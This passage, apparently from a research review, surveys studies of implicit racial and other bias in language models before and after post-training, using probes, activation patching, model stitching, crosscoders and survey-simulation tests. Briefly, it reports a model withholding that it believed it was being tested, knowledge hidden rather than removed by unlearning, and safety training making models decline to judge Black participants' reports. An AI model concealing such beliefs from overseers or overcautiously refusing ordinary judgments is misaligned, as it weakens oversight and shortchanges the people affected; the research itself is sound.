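The most damaging objection is that the post-trained model may have been answering a question about colours. Pistols and rifles are often black, and English speakers talk of black moods and black markets and associate white with innocence. Someone who had to write "black" or "white" after "walkman" and "grenade" might well put "black" after "grenade" without thinking of race. The patching result supports this objection because it indicates that the model treated the words as colours, and telling the model to treat them that way hardly changed its answers.

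Sun and colleagues anticipate the objection by judging bias from the reader's viewpoint. They count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. This is a reasonable standard for text a company shows the public, since a Black reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" has reason to object however the model produced the pairing. But meeting this standard for bias doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse, and the result for names suggests that on this test it would not.

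They can also point to the interventions, in which representing race changed what the model wrote. A critic can agree that the model first treated the words as colours and answered differently when it treated them as races, but the two sides would still disagree about whether to call the first answers racial bias. To show that the problem matters in practice, researchers would need to find that the model also mistakes race for colour in sentences about people, which contain far more context than a list of two words.

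Apsel and Jones provide some evidence from newer models, using a similar word-pairing test for fifteen stereotypes. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first reasoned in writing. Their score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. Reasoning reduced the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, scored 0.130, while GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.413.

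Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most, but didn't change the one between skin tone and unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, while a list that combines "Black" and "White" with guilty and innocent words is easier to recognize as being about race. Reasoning also didn't change associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of "cause". Both findings fit the idea that models correct a stereotype once they recognize it.

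However, Apsel and Jones did not examine activations. Reasoning also made almost no difference to Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from the family that Sun and colleagues studied. Its average score was 0.462 without reasoning and 0.461 with it.

### Does post-training increase implicit bias?

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison on another family of models, but other studies have tested parts of it. The most useful ones avoid the words "black" and "white". *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), co-written by Sun's co-author Valentin Hofmann, tested whether models judge speakers by dialect. It found that training on human feedback weakened the stereotypes about African Americans that OpenAI's models expressed when the text mentioned race, but not those that dialect alone evoked.

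Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, applied the dialect test to Llama 3 8B before and after preference training, a form of post-training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. They took tweets in African American English along with translations into standard American English, and measured how likely the model was to describe each writer with a given trait:

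association = average of log [P(trait | African American English) ÷ P(trait | standard English)]

A positive value means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English. The test uses probabilities instead of written answers, so a base model doesn't lose points for failing to follow instructions. The colour objection doesn't apply either.

Barnhart and colleagues tried three methods of preference training, and the overall pattern hardly changed. Before and after this training, the model linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English. Meta's own post-trained version, which had much more training, treated favourable and unfavourable traits more alike, but it linked nearly all of them more strongly with standard English, which Barnhart and colleagues regard as a new bias. These results suggest that post-training is poor at removing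 implicit bias, but they give little support to the stronger claim that it usually increases such bias.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) suggests the same for a much smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. It used a test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, where a score of 0.5 is neutral. The model's score for race was 0.567 after the first stage of post-training and 0.561 at the end of the last stage reported. Both scores come after the first stage, so they can't rule out a change during it.

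Studies that compare how post-trained models answer different kinds of questions give mixed results. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used questions that suggest a person's group through typical characteristics, without naming it. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer, all eight models with public weights were more biased on these questions than on questions that named the group. Three closed commercial models had nearly the same bias scores on both kinds of questions.

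Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models on seven tasks and described a similar gap, including for caste. Models would refuse to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee, then put "Brahmin" in a sentence about someone pure and sacred. But some of their figures show the opposite pattern. When asked to choose between groups, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time, and all of its remaining choices followed the stereotype. When completing sentences, it hardly ever refused, but only 57% of its answers were stereotyped. The researchers work for a company that sells AI security products, which is a reason to check the figures before accepting their summary. These results show that measured bias can depend heavily on the task and on how researchers count refusals.

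A model may also represent a category without expressing it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible and asked them to guess the workers' gender. The models called at least 88% of the hairdressers and 72% of the babysitters male. Yet for some occupations, including babysitters, the activations were closer to words for women than to words for men. This association was strongest in the middle or later layers and faded before the answer. Similarly, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that models whose decisions looked fair still represented Black and white names differently. In such cases, teaching the model to recognize the category would not help, because the model already represents it.

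### Race and ethnicity cues in three models

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained linear probes on the final layer of three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to tell apart statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. Accuracy was about 75% in all three. These models therefore represent race in at least some cases, which agrees with the result for names in Llama 3. But the statements were often explicit about the group, so they didn't test the ambiguous case. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show what post-training changed.

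They then used sentences from hospital notes. Some stated the patient's race, and others gave only a proxy, such as a need for an interpreter or a country of origin. To see what each probe had learned, they compared its direction with the model's vocabulary. Probes trained on stated race were closest to words such as "Asian" and "African". Probes for white patients that were trained on proxies were closest to "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the language mentioned most often in notes about white patients. Such a probe would probably do badly in a hospital where few white patients came from Russia.

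The models used such proxies in different ways. When Hu and colleagues asked them to infer race from notes with only indirect cues, Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made 36 errors in total and Mistral made 21. Mistral's most common error was to label white patients as Black. A finding about Llama may therefore not hold for another model family, even one of about the same size.

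Hu and colleagues tested what caused the errors by reversing the effect of certain neurons, single units whose output can make particular words more likely. They chose neurons in the last four layers that pointed in the same direction as a probe. Reversing neurons tied to stated race corrected all of Qwen's errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Reversing neurons tied to proxies worked less well, probably because other parts of the network carry the same information.

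These figures overstate how well the edit would work as a remedy. A neuron that promotes the word "Asian" affects the answer directly, so reversing it may only prevent the model from writing that word, leaving it two options to choose from. The team also edited only notes the model had got wrong, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the edit would make wrong. With a stronger edit, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the groups.

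Race is also hard to separate from colour in these neurons. Hu and colleagues assigned one neuron in Qwen to Black people, and it promotes "black", "Black" and two Chinese words, one of which means the colour. Editing that neuron could change what the model writes about paint as well as patients.

### When a model recognizes race and withholds judgment

Sun and colleagues recommend making models more aware of race so that their safety training takes effect. Whether this helps people depends on what the training makes the model do. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* that safety training can lead models to disregard what Black people tell them.

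Arnold and colleagues told models from OpenAI and Anthropic that someone had drawn a coloured chip from one of two urns, and that another participant had drawn a second chip and reported its colour. The model had to judge how likely the report was to be true before using it to work out which urn the chips came from. A report with a reliability of 0.5 is worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true. They kept the evidence the same and changed only the description of the participant.

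In the model configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to judge the report, and so treated it as worthless, 46% of the time when the participant was Black and 9% when the participant was white. When it did make a judgment, it trusted Black participants slightly more. An auditor who looked only at those judgments would have found no bias against them. The loss from declining is

π × (d − 0.5),

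where π is how often the model declines and d is the average reliability it assigns otherwise. If d were 0.8 for both groups, the loss would be 0.46 × 0.3 ≈ 0.14 for Black participants and 0.09 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03 for white ones.

The models' explanations depended more on the word used than on the group it named. They cited race as a reason for declining when the description said "Black", but not when a Spanish prompt used *negro*. They cited ethnicity for the Spanish word *indígena*, but never for the English "Indigenous". This supports Sun and colleagues' idea that a model's restraint depends on whether it recognizes a word as naming a protected group. It also shows that recognizing the word can hurt the people the restraint is meant to protect.

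Telling the models to ignore the descriptions made them decline to judge most participants, including those without a description. Feedback worked better. Arnold and colleagues had five configurations play twelve rounds and told them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white participants with the same record differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations.

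## Human and AI authorship in language models before and after post-training

After post-training, Llama 3 seemed to lose the racial sense of "black" and "white" in its early layers, but the experiments couldn't show whether the representation itself had changed or only how it was read out. This matters to developers because a model that has lost a distinction has to learn it again, while one that still makes the distinction but doesn't use it in its answers may need only a little further training. In the second case, an auditor can meanwhile read the category from the activations.

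Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The category was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This category is a good test because the researcher knows the right answer and the evidence for it is in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall facts.

The study used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI messages on the same topics. Each prompt asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and Laubrock recorded how much more probable one was than the other under the model. The order of the two options strongly affected the results,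 so Laubrock averaged over both orders. OLMo 2's base model, for example, classified 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other.

### Sensitivity and bias

A model can judge authorship badly because it can't tell the texts apart or because it leans towards one answer. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

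Here a hit is an AI text that the model calls AI, and a false alarm is a human text that it calls AI. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a model calls 84% of AI texts and 50% of human texts AI. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.5) is 0, d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A model that answers "AI" less often might call 50% of AI texts and 16% of human texts AI, which also gives a d′ of about 0 − (−1) = 1. The two models are equally sensitive and differ only in their criterion, which is how much evidence it takes for them to answer "AI".

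Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A model with 50% hits and 84% false alarms has a d′ of −1, meaning it rates human writing as more typical of AI than AI writing is. A general bias against answering "AI" can't cause this, because that would lower both hits and false alarms.

Many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer, which makes hit rates uninformative. Laubrock therefore computed d′ from the graded probabilities, as √2 · z(AUROC). An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1.

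A pilot study with commercial models shows why it is useful to distinguish a badly placed criterion from poor ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI, but its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its problem was mostly a badly placed criterion. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it usually ranked human messages above AI ones, and changing the criterion could not correct that.

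### Probes and answers

Laubrock trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through each network. The table compares their median d′ with the average d′ of the six models' own answers to the same prompt:

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
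| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Probes on the models' activations separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers hardly reflected this distinction. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The models therefore had access to ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, but the probe results are not evidence that they had a deeper concept of authorship.

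Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (uncertainty range 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. When two other prompt wordings were included, the average drop was 0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Sensitivity therefore tends to fall across models, but an auditor couldn't assume that it fell in any particular one.

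The worst result was for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments, with a d′ of −1.30 in its usual chat format. Given one human and one AI segment chosen at random, it would favor "AI" more strongly for the human segment about 82% of the time.

Some developers published a version of their model after each stage of post-training. In most cases the change came during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, d′ for Apertus, an open Swiss model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero.

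Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI authorship. In these messages, those features were more typical of human writing, because current models can imitate casual chat. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of stiff, formal AI prose, though the study couldn't test this. Including sixteen correctly labelled examples in the prompt usually raised d′, but the post-trained models still scored below their base versions in all five comparisons.

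Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to being told what share of the texts came from AI. An ideal judge told that the share is 80% instead of 20% should multiply its odds of "AI" by 16. The base models' log odds shifted by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. In five of the six post-trained models, they shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, partly because these models' probabilities had become more extreme in general.

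### Locating the change

If post-training does not change the representation, a probe trained on the base model should also work on the post-trained one. It did at the tokens of the text itself, where the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, where the answer forms, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Most probes on the newspaper and textbook material were already at the highest d′ the test could measure, which could have hidden a loss at the text tokens. Scores on the chat messages were below that maximum, and the largest average loss for any model there was still only 0.16.

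Post-training rearranged the information about authorship at the last token, where the model had to use it, and in four of the six model families it also weakened some of that information. In each of these four, for at least one type of text, even a new probe trained on the post-trained version identified authorship at the last token less well than a probe trained on the base model.

Probes don't show what causes an answer, so Laubrock also used model stitching to combine the two versions of a model. This method feeds activations from the lower layers of one version, unchanged, into the upper layers of the other. It works here because both versions started from the same weights. If post-training had altered only the last steps before the answer, the result would depend on which version supplied the upper layers.

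The decline came from changes to the early layers. A version of Apertus with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 0.59 on the textbook summaries, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. When the first 8 layers came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ fell to −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first 6 layers with the fine-tuned ones was enough to produce the whole decline.

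A stitched model can behave unlike either of the models it combines, as the score of −0.50 shows, since the fine-tuned Apertus scored −0.04. Stitching caused almost no distortion on a control task, judging simple facts, but the models were good at that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is performing close to chance. Stitching therefore identifies layers whose weights are enough to produce the change, but it doesn't prove that the change happens in those layers.

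Early layers process every token, including those of the question, so the stitching result doesn't mean that the model processed the text itself differently. To find which tokens mattered, Laubrock used activation patching between the two versions. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the text left d′ nearly unchanged (−0.11). Giving it the base model's activations for the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost exactly the base model's level. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the question and answer cue eliminated its ability to distinguish human from AI text.

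By layer 16, however, later tokens have already drawn information from the text, so patching the text's activations there may miss their effect. Laubrock repeated the exchange at twelve depths. In OLMo 2, the text's activations made no difference at any depth. In Apertus, moving them into the base model reproduced between 22% and 46% of the decline at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onward. So post-training changed how later tokens used the text in OLMo 2, and in Apertus it also changed the representation of the text to some extent.

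### Negated statements

The German texts can't be shared, so Laubrock repeated the analysis with public sets of true and false statements. One set contains negations such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The models' d′, which here can't exceed 4.54, was as follows:

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, after post-training | Answers, base | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
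| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of the four models that had misread negation, although probes could already distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly before post-training. The two Gemma base models seldom answered with "True" or "False", so their low scores are less certain. In Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked negated statements in reverse order. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and country match, and the base models' answers may have followed the same cue.

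Patching showed that better readout didn't fully explain this improvement either. Laubrock moved only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the improvement. The effect remained when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement even before it reads the question. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement was in the tokens after the statement. The truth probes could not have revealed this difference between the models because they read only the last token and were already perfectly accurate.

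The training data may explain why judgments of truth improved while judgments of AI authorship got worse. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search used set phrases, so it may have missed requests worded differently, and a correlation between training data and performance on only two tasks is weak evidence by itself.

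### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock therefore varied the data directly. Every version of the experiment fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also included 1,994 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a German news article, with either correct or random labels. The resulting d′ of the answers was:

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | No judgments added |
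|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on about two thousand correct labels taught the model to use information it already had, and the ability extended to textbook summaries written by a different AI. But the same training made its answers about chat messages worse than guessing. The model still represented the distinction, since a probe could separate human from AI chat messages almost as well after the training (1.32, compared with 1.42 before).

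The reversal came from the texts, because the features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model ordered the chat messages in reverse, with a d′ of −0.44. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chat messages correlated with that probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. A developer who uses examples from one setting to correct how a model uses a category can therefore reverse that use in another setting.

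The experiment doesn't explain the original decline of 0.34. Training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it, perhaps because they were only 2% of the full set. All six models are small by current standards, and larger ones may not order the texts in reverse.

### Reusing a probe after its direction has rotated

An auditor who has trained a probe on one model would like to reuse it on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. Each of four base models had two successors. One was the developer's own assistant, and the other was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with this stronger reasoning model. The probes were trained on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the harmless and the harmful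 ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

In each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Distillation rotated this direction by 30 to 35 degrees. The old probe's AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and it changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models.

Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the d′ that a new probe could reach. At 30 degrees, that is 87%, so a d′ of 2 would fall to 1.73, and the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The old probes actually kept between 88% and 98%. Movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't change its score, so part of the rotation was probably in directions the probe doesn't use. The distilled models also separated the two classes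 slightly better than the base models had, which offset some of the loss.

The size of the rotation did not predict how well a probe transferred. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. An auditor should therefore test the old probe on labelled prompts from the new model rather than rely on the size of the rotation.

Scores can also shift while AUROC stays stable, as they did for chest X-ray classifiers with a shared cut-off. On a second collection of prompts, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. The same probes and cut-off flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. Changing the prompts also reduced detection, as a cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the second.

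The results agree with Laubrock's for the tokens of the text itself. Tsatsos gave the models bare prompts, with no question or chat markers after them, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. The study didn't examine the position where a model forms an answer, which is where Laubrock's probes transferred badly. It also didn't measure what the models did with the requests.

### Listing what two versions share

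Probes, stitching and patching all require a category that someone has already named. A crosscoder instead learns a single set of features from the activations of both the base model and the post-trained model. For each token, an encoder turns both models' activations into one list of feature strengths, most of them zero. One decoder then approximates the base model's activations from that list, and another approximates the post-trained model's. Each feature therefore has a vector in each decoder, and the vector's length indicates how much the corresponding model uses that feature.

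Researchers summarise the two lengths as a score from 0 to 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) treats a feature as belonging only to the base model if it scores below 0.1, only to the chat model if it scores above 0.9, and to both if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If a feature for race appeared only in the base model, an auditor would have reason to suspect that post-training had removed it.

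It would be only a suspicion, because the same paper found two ways a shared feature can look exclusive to the chat model. Training a crosscoder usually includes a penalty that keeps the list of features short. If the base model uses a feature weakly, the penalty can shrink the feature's vector for that model to zero even though the feature is present. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same information in the base model from a combination of other features. In the standard crosscoder, most features that seemed new in the chat model had one of these problems.

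Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features that only one version has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that they tend to find shared features because training rewards features that help rebuild both versions. A crosscoder is therefore a good way to find categories worth testing, and a probe on each version can then check whether a category has really disappeared.

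Comparing single neurons does not require training a dictionary of features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Even training designed to delete information may therefore mainly change whether the model expresses it.

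### Tools that put activations into words

Other tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an auditor can find a category without having thought of it first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The reward rises as the recovered activations get closer to the originals. The descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them.

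This training does not directly reward true descriptions. If the first copy wrote "nurse" for every hospital worker and the second learned to convert "nurse" into the right numbers, the pair would do well but mislead an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt. Their approach has one advantage over the experiment in which Llama 3 described its own activations, because reconstruction quality gives at least some test of whether a description carries information.

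A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that correspond to a model's activations at a given layer. It relies on an average over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved version that gives little weight to the worst groups of positions and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. Such filters could remove a rare word that an auditor needs, such as the name of a small caste, so it makes sense to inspect the unfiltered list too.

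Anthropic already uses such tools beyond research. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. If a description mentions a patient's race, an overseer has good reason to run a probe or a patching experiment, but the absence of a mention is poor evidence that the model has no representation of race.

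### What to repeat after each round of training

An auditor has to measure the model's answers again after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to the category. Both versions of the model should be tested with the same labelled examples and prompts, with the answer options in both orders. The test should cover each kind of text the model will handle, since training on news improved the judgment of textbook summaries but reversed that of chat messages. Reporting d′ beside the share of each answer shows whether the model has become less able to tell the groups apart or has only shifted its criterion for choosing an answer.

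Probes may need less work. The auditor can first run the old probe on the new model's activations. If it still ranks the examples well, the auditor can keep it and set a new cut-off. If it doesn't, training a new probe can show whether the category is no longer readable from the activations or is just represented differently. The auditor should run both checks at the last token as well as at the tokens of the text, and compare the results with those of a classifier given only the words.

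Auditors need to retest whether a model uses a category after each round of training. If patching showed last year that a hiring model's scores didn't depend on gender, later fine-tuning could have changed the readout so that the scores now depend on a representation of gender the model already had. To repeat the test and find where a change arose, the auditor needs the weights of both versions, so developers should keep the earlier one and give auditors access to it.

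## Opinion groups in models that simulate survey respondents

A model only has to separate two groups to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A model that answers survey questions on behalf of many groups also has to place them correctly relative to one another, giving similar answers for groups with similar opinions.

Researchers use models to simulate survey respondents because surveys are slow and expensive, and small groups are hard to reach. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) note in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that one wave of a major US survey panel includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a model can produce a thousand simulated ones cheaply. Researchers also test questionnaires on simulated respondents before sending them to people. Opinion questions have no right answer, so a simulation succeeds if the share of simulated respondents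 choosing each option matches the share in the real group.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes three ways to assign a model to a group. The prompt can give the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, describe it in a short biography, or tell the model to pretend to be a member. The researcher then records the probability the model assigns to each answer option.

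### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. They covered 16 identities, such as Black men, millennials and people with impaired vision, and asked open-ended questions about topics such as immigration or what life is like for the group. For each identity, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imitating a member, then measured which the models' answers resembled more.

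For some groups, the models' answers were more like the imitators' answers. On the question about each group's life in America, four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question on immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

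Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this misportrayal to the training text. Writers seldom state their own group, so text that mentions a blind person often comes from someone who can see. When a prompt used a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black", the model's answers often moved closer to those of Black people. Using names can't help with identities that names don't reveal.

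The models' answers also varied less than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five positions on a rating scale. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. But the text of the models' answers was also less varied. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more common, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

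Flattening can also mean that different groups answer too similarly, which is a separate problem. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 imagined members of a group among the answer options, and the answers within each group were more spread out than real ones. The way researchers ask therefore affects the results. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the percentages a model states for a group match the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities of its answers reflect what the model itself would answer.

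### Comparing distances between groups

If a model's answers hardly differ between groups, the model may not represent the groups' differences, or it may represent them but not use them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined both possibilities in Mistral-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights. It used 169 groups from 15 Pew surveys. Each group, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, was defined by two features.

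Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of distances:

1. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their answers were on every question both had answered, up to 300 questions, and took the average. The distance on one question is the share of people who would have to change their answer, multiplied by how many steps they would have to move along the scale. If 10% of a group would have to move two steps to match another group, the distance is 0.2.
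2. Robbani then gave the model a sentence stating the two features of a group and saved the activations at the last token. The model distance between two groups is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations.
3. The last step ranks both lists of distances from smallest to largest and computes the correlation between the ranks.

An example with three groups shows the calculation:

| Pair | Survey distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
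|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

Here the order matches, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. If the last two pairs swapped model distances, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

Only the order of the distances counts, because steps on an answer scale and angles between activations have no common unit. If all the model distances were a tenth as large, ρ would still be 1. With three pairs, a random order would match perfectly one time in six. Robbani compared groups only within a type, such as age with party, and had between 153 and 528 pairs for each type.

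### Correcting for the best of many locations

Robbani computed this score at 1,089 locations in the network. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Another 33 were points along the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and 32 were the outputs of the blocks that process each token separately.

The best of so many scores will be fairly high even if no head represents anything about opinions. To measure this, Robbani shuffled the group names in the survey data, scored all the heads again and kept the best score, repeating this 2,000 times. For each type of group, 95% of these best scores were below a limit, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the types. With the real group names, the best head scored above the limit for every type.

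The winning score is still inflated, since Robbani chose the head for its high score. Two further tests therefore separated choosing from scoring. One picked the best head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, 200 times over. The other picked it using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. The corrected column gives the range of the two results:

| Type of group | Best point in the residual stream | Best head, uncorrected | Best head, corrected |
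|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

Mistral-7B's arrangement of some groups largely matched the arrangement of their opinions, but the match was poor for race and religion. For that category, the best attention head's score ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the wording of the prompt, and which head scored best depended on which half of the data was used. The category was also the weakest in Qwen3-8B and in two versions of it that other researchers had trained further to simulate people.

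Some of the agreement comes from the words in the prompts. Neighbouring education levels, for example, have similar names, and people at those levels also tend to have similar opinions. A small text model given only the feature names scored 0.64 for education and income. Robbani therefore took one head in layer 11 that had done well across types and removed the part of its score that the names could explain. The head still scored between 0.35 and 0.59 for five types, although education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The remaining score for race and religion was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

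A high score also doesn't show that the model represents both features that define a group. If opinions differ much more by party than by age, a model that ignored age could still arrange groups defined by age and party fairly well.

### Swapping the identity in the prompt

To test whether the model used the identity in its prompt, Robbani replaced the whole identity and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to the new group's real ones. The swap brought them closer by about 0.004 on average, less than 2% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the predicted answers differed by 1.7.

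Much of the total error has nothing to do with groups, so comparing the shift with it is a harsh test. But the shift is also small compared with real differences between groups. On another set of questions, the answers of a group defined by age and party differed from the average of the other groups by about 0.13.

On the same questions, swapping the identity moved the predictions of the assistant version of Mistral-7B by 3.9% of their error, only slightly more than the 3.2% for the base model. The assistant version's predictions moved in the right direction more reliably, but their total error was nearly twice as large.

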